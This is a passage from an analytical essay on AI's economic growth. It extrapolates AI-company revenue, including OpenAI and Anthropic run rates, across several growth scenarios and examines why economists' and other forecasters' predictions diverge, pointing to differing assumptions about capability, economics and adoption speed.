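The planner invests far more in AI than real investors do. Its optimal investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, some 56 times the $448 billion that Epoch AI estimates Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent on all their capital projects that year. GATE is therefore more useful for estimating how fast an economy could grow if it invested as much in AI as was sensible than for predicting what it will do. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

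### Extrapolating revenue

A forecaster can avoid modeling tasks by extrapolating AI companies' revenue, which reflects both what AI can do and how much people use it. An extrapolation from December 2025 started from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole world, would take 5,000-fold growth, or 12.3 doublings. At about two doublings a year, revenue would reach that level in six years, near the end of 2031.

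Revenue has since grown faster than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion by October 31, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (PYMNTS) puts OpenAI near $50 billion. These figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total of about $131 billion mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share.

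From $131 billion, $100 trillion is 9.6 doublings away. The date depends on which growth rate continues:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time | Reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9-fold | Both companies, January to October 2026 | 4.7 months | Mid-2030 |
| 4.1-fold | The December 2025 extrapolation | 5.9 months | Mid-2031 |
| 3-fold | You and Bye's example | 7.6 months | Late 2032 |
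| 2.4-fold | Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 9.5 months | Mid-2034 |
| 1.7-fold | Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 | 16 months | 2039 |

The last row assumes that Anthropic earns $195 billion in 2028, the middle of the target range PYMNTS reports, and that both companies then keep growing at the pace this implies. Anthropic may well beat that target. Investors had cut their forecasts for its end-of-2026 run rate to about $74 billion, and Anthropic passed that figure two months early. Still, Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

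None of these dates is a realistic forecast for $100 trillion, because AI companies cannot capture almost the entire output of the world economy. Computing costs would also limit them. Anthropic earned $1.70 in the third quarter for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, revenue of $100 trillion would require about $59 trillion of computing a year, more than half of world output. Cheaper computing would ease this limit, but customers would probably expect lower prices too.

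Growth usually slows long before a company reaches limits like these, because the easiest customers sign up first and eventually most people who want the product have it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* compares OpenAI with four companies that grew unusually fast past $10 billion in revenue: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Of the four, only Google later reached $100 billion. Google's revenue was doubling each year when it first reached $10 billion, while OpenAI's was tripling at that point.

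AI revenue growth has already slowed like this once. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and then threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge may be similar, because coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to attract a lot of new spending. Growth would then slow until AI became good enough for another large category of work, such as office jobs outside programming.

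A gradual slowdown in growth greatly lowers projected revenue. If revenue tripled in the next year, doubled in the year after, and then grew by 50% and 25%, it would reach about $1.5 trillion after four years. If it tripled every year instead, it would reach $10.6 trillion. Both paths are identical for the first year, so we could not use the next year's revenue to distinguish them.

### Why forecasters disagree

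Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Forecasters may disagree about how capable AI will be, or about what effects the same capabilities would have on the economy.

Cunningham favors the first explanation. He reviewed 14 forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would become more capable, and less about how fast businesses would adopt it or how easily it could replace people.

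The forecasts in his review assume very different levels of AI capability. Daron Acemoglu's, one of the lowest, starts from estimates that AI can help with 20% of US tasks and that using it will be profitable for 23% of those within ten years. Saving 27% of labor costs on these tasks, which are 4.6% of the total, would raise productivity by 0.7% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh suppose that AI can do every task within 20 years, and they get growth of 18% a year.

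But capability explains only part of that gap. If AI could help with all tasks instead of 20%, Acemoglu's calculation would give a productivity gain of about 3.6% over ten years. If using AI were also profitable for every task, the gain would be about 15%, or 1.4% a year. More capable AI would save more than the 27% assumed in the calculation, but growth of 18% a year also depends on the economic assumption that the economy can keep adding AI workers and use them to produce still more.

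In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from Cunningham's. They asked economists, AI professionals, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public to estimate the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and to predict what would happen to the economy in each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

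The economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14% on average. Their median forecast for average annual GDP growth over the five years to 2030 was 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attributed about 84% of the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts to each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% to disagreement about what growth would be in a given scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario would happen.

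The economists' other answers help explain why the last figure is so small. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving those 13 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises expected growth by less than 0.2 points, because growth in the two scenarios differs by only 1.3 points. Forecasts of growth within the rapid scenario varied much more, with the middle half between 2.9% and 4.5%. If the economists had forecast 15% growth in the rapid scenario, the same shift in probability would have raised expected growth by 1.7 points.

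Both findings can therefore be right about the forecasts they cover. Disagreement about capability hardly matters among people who think even very capable AI will change growth only a little, but it matters a great deal among people who expect such AI to transform the economy. Cunningham compared forecasts from both groups, while the 0.3% comes from economists who mostly belong to the first group.

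The survey's scenarios are also broad. Two economists could both accept rapid progress, but one might picture AI that barely outperforms people while the other pictures AI that is far ahead of them. The resulting gap in their growth forecasts would show up in the survey as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it had a limited effect, since respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

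Comparing the survey with the Anthropic Institute's scenarios suggests that economic assumptions matter a lot. In the Institute's extreme scenario, AI takes part in 30% of all work, GDP grows by about 8% a year over the same five years, and unemployment reaches almost 12% by 2030. The survey's rapid scenario has more capable AI, including robots that can work in any home or factory, yet the economists' median forecasts are 3.3% growth and 6% unemployment.

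A later panel, in February 2026, considered rapid progress more likely than the original respondents had but made much the same economic forecasts. This fits Karger and colleagues' conclusion, although both surveys took place before most of 2026's progress.

Diffusion may explain much of the difference. The survey's scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so any disagreement about adoption counts as a disagreement about economic effects. Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Generative AI assisted about 3% of US work hours in 2024, and the median economist expected 10% by 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario. These forecasts imply that the share doubles about every three and a half years, or every two years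 in the rapid scenario.

The assumed speed of adoption can matter more than a small error in the date of a new capability. On the curves that Korinek and colleagues use, adoption takes about 3 years to rise from 10% to 50% in the extreme scenario, 4.3 in the substantial one and 9.5 in the modest one. If AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2027 and businesses then adopt it along these curves, it would be used for half of the suitable work in 2030 at the earliest, and possibly not until the late 2030s.

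Revenue is some evidence that adoption is going faster this time, but we can't tell from revenue alone how much of the growth comes from adoption and how much from better AI. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if AI stopped improving, as more people took up existing AI. If each improvement in AI starts a new wave of adoption, revenue could keep growing quickly for as long as capability does. But if most customers adopt AI once and then settle into a stable level of use, revenue growth could slow while capability keeps doubling.
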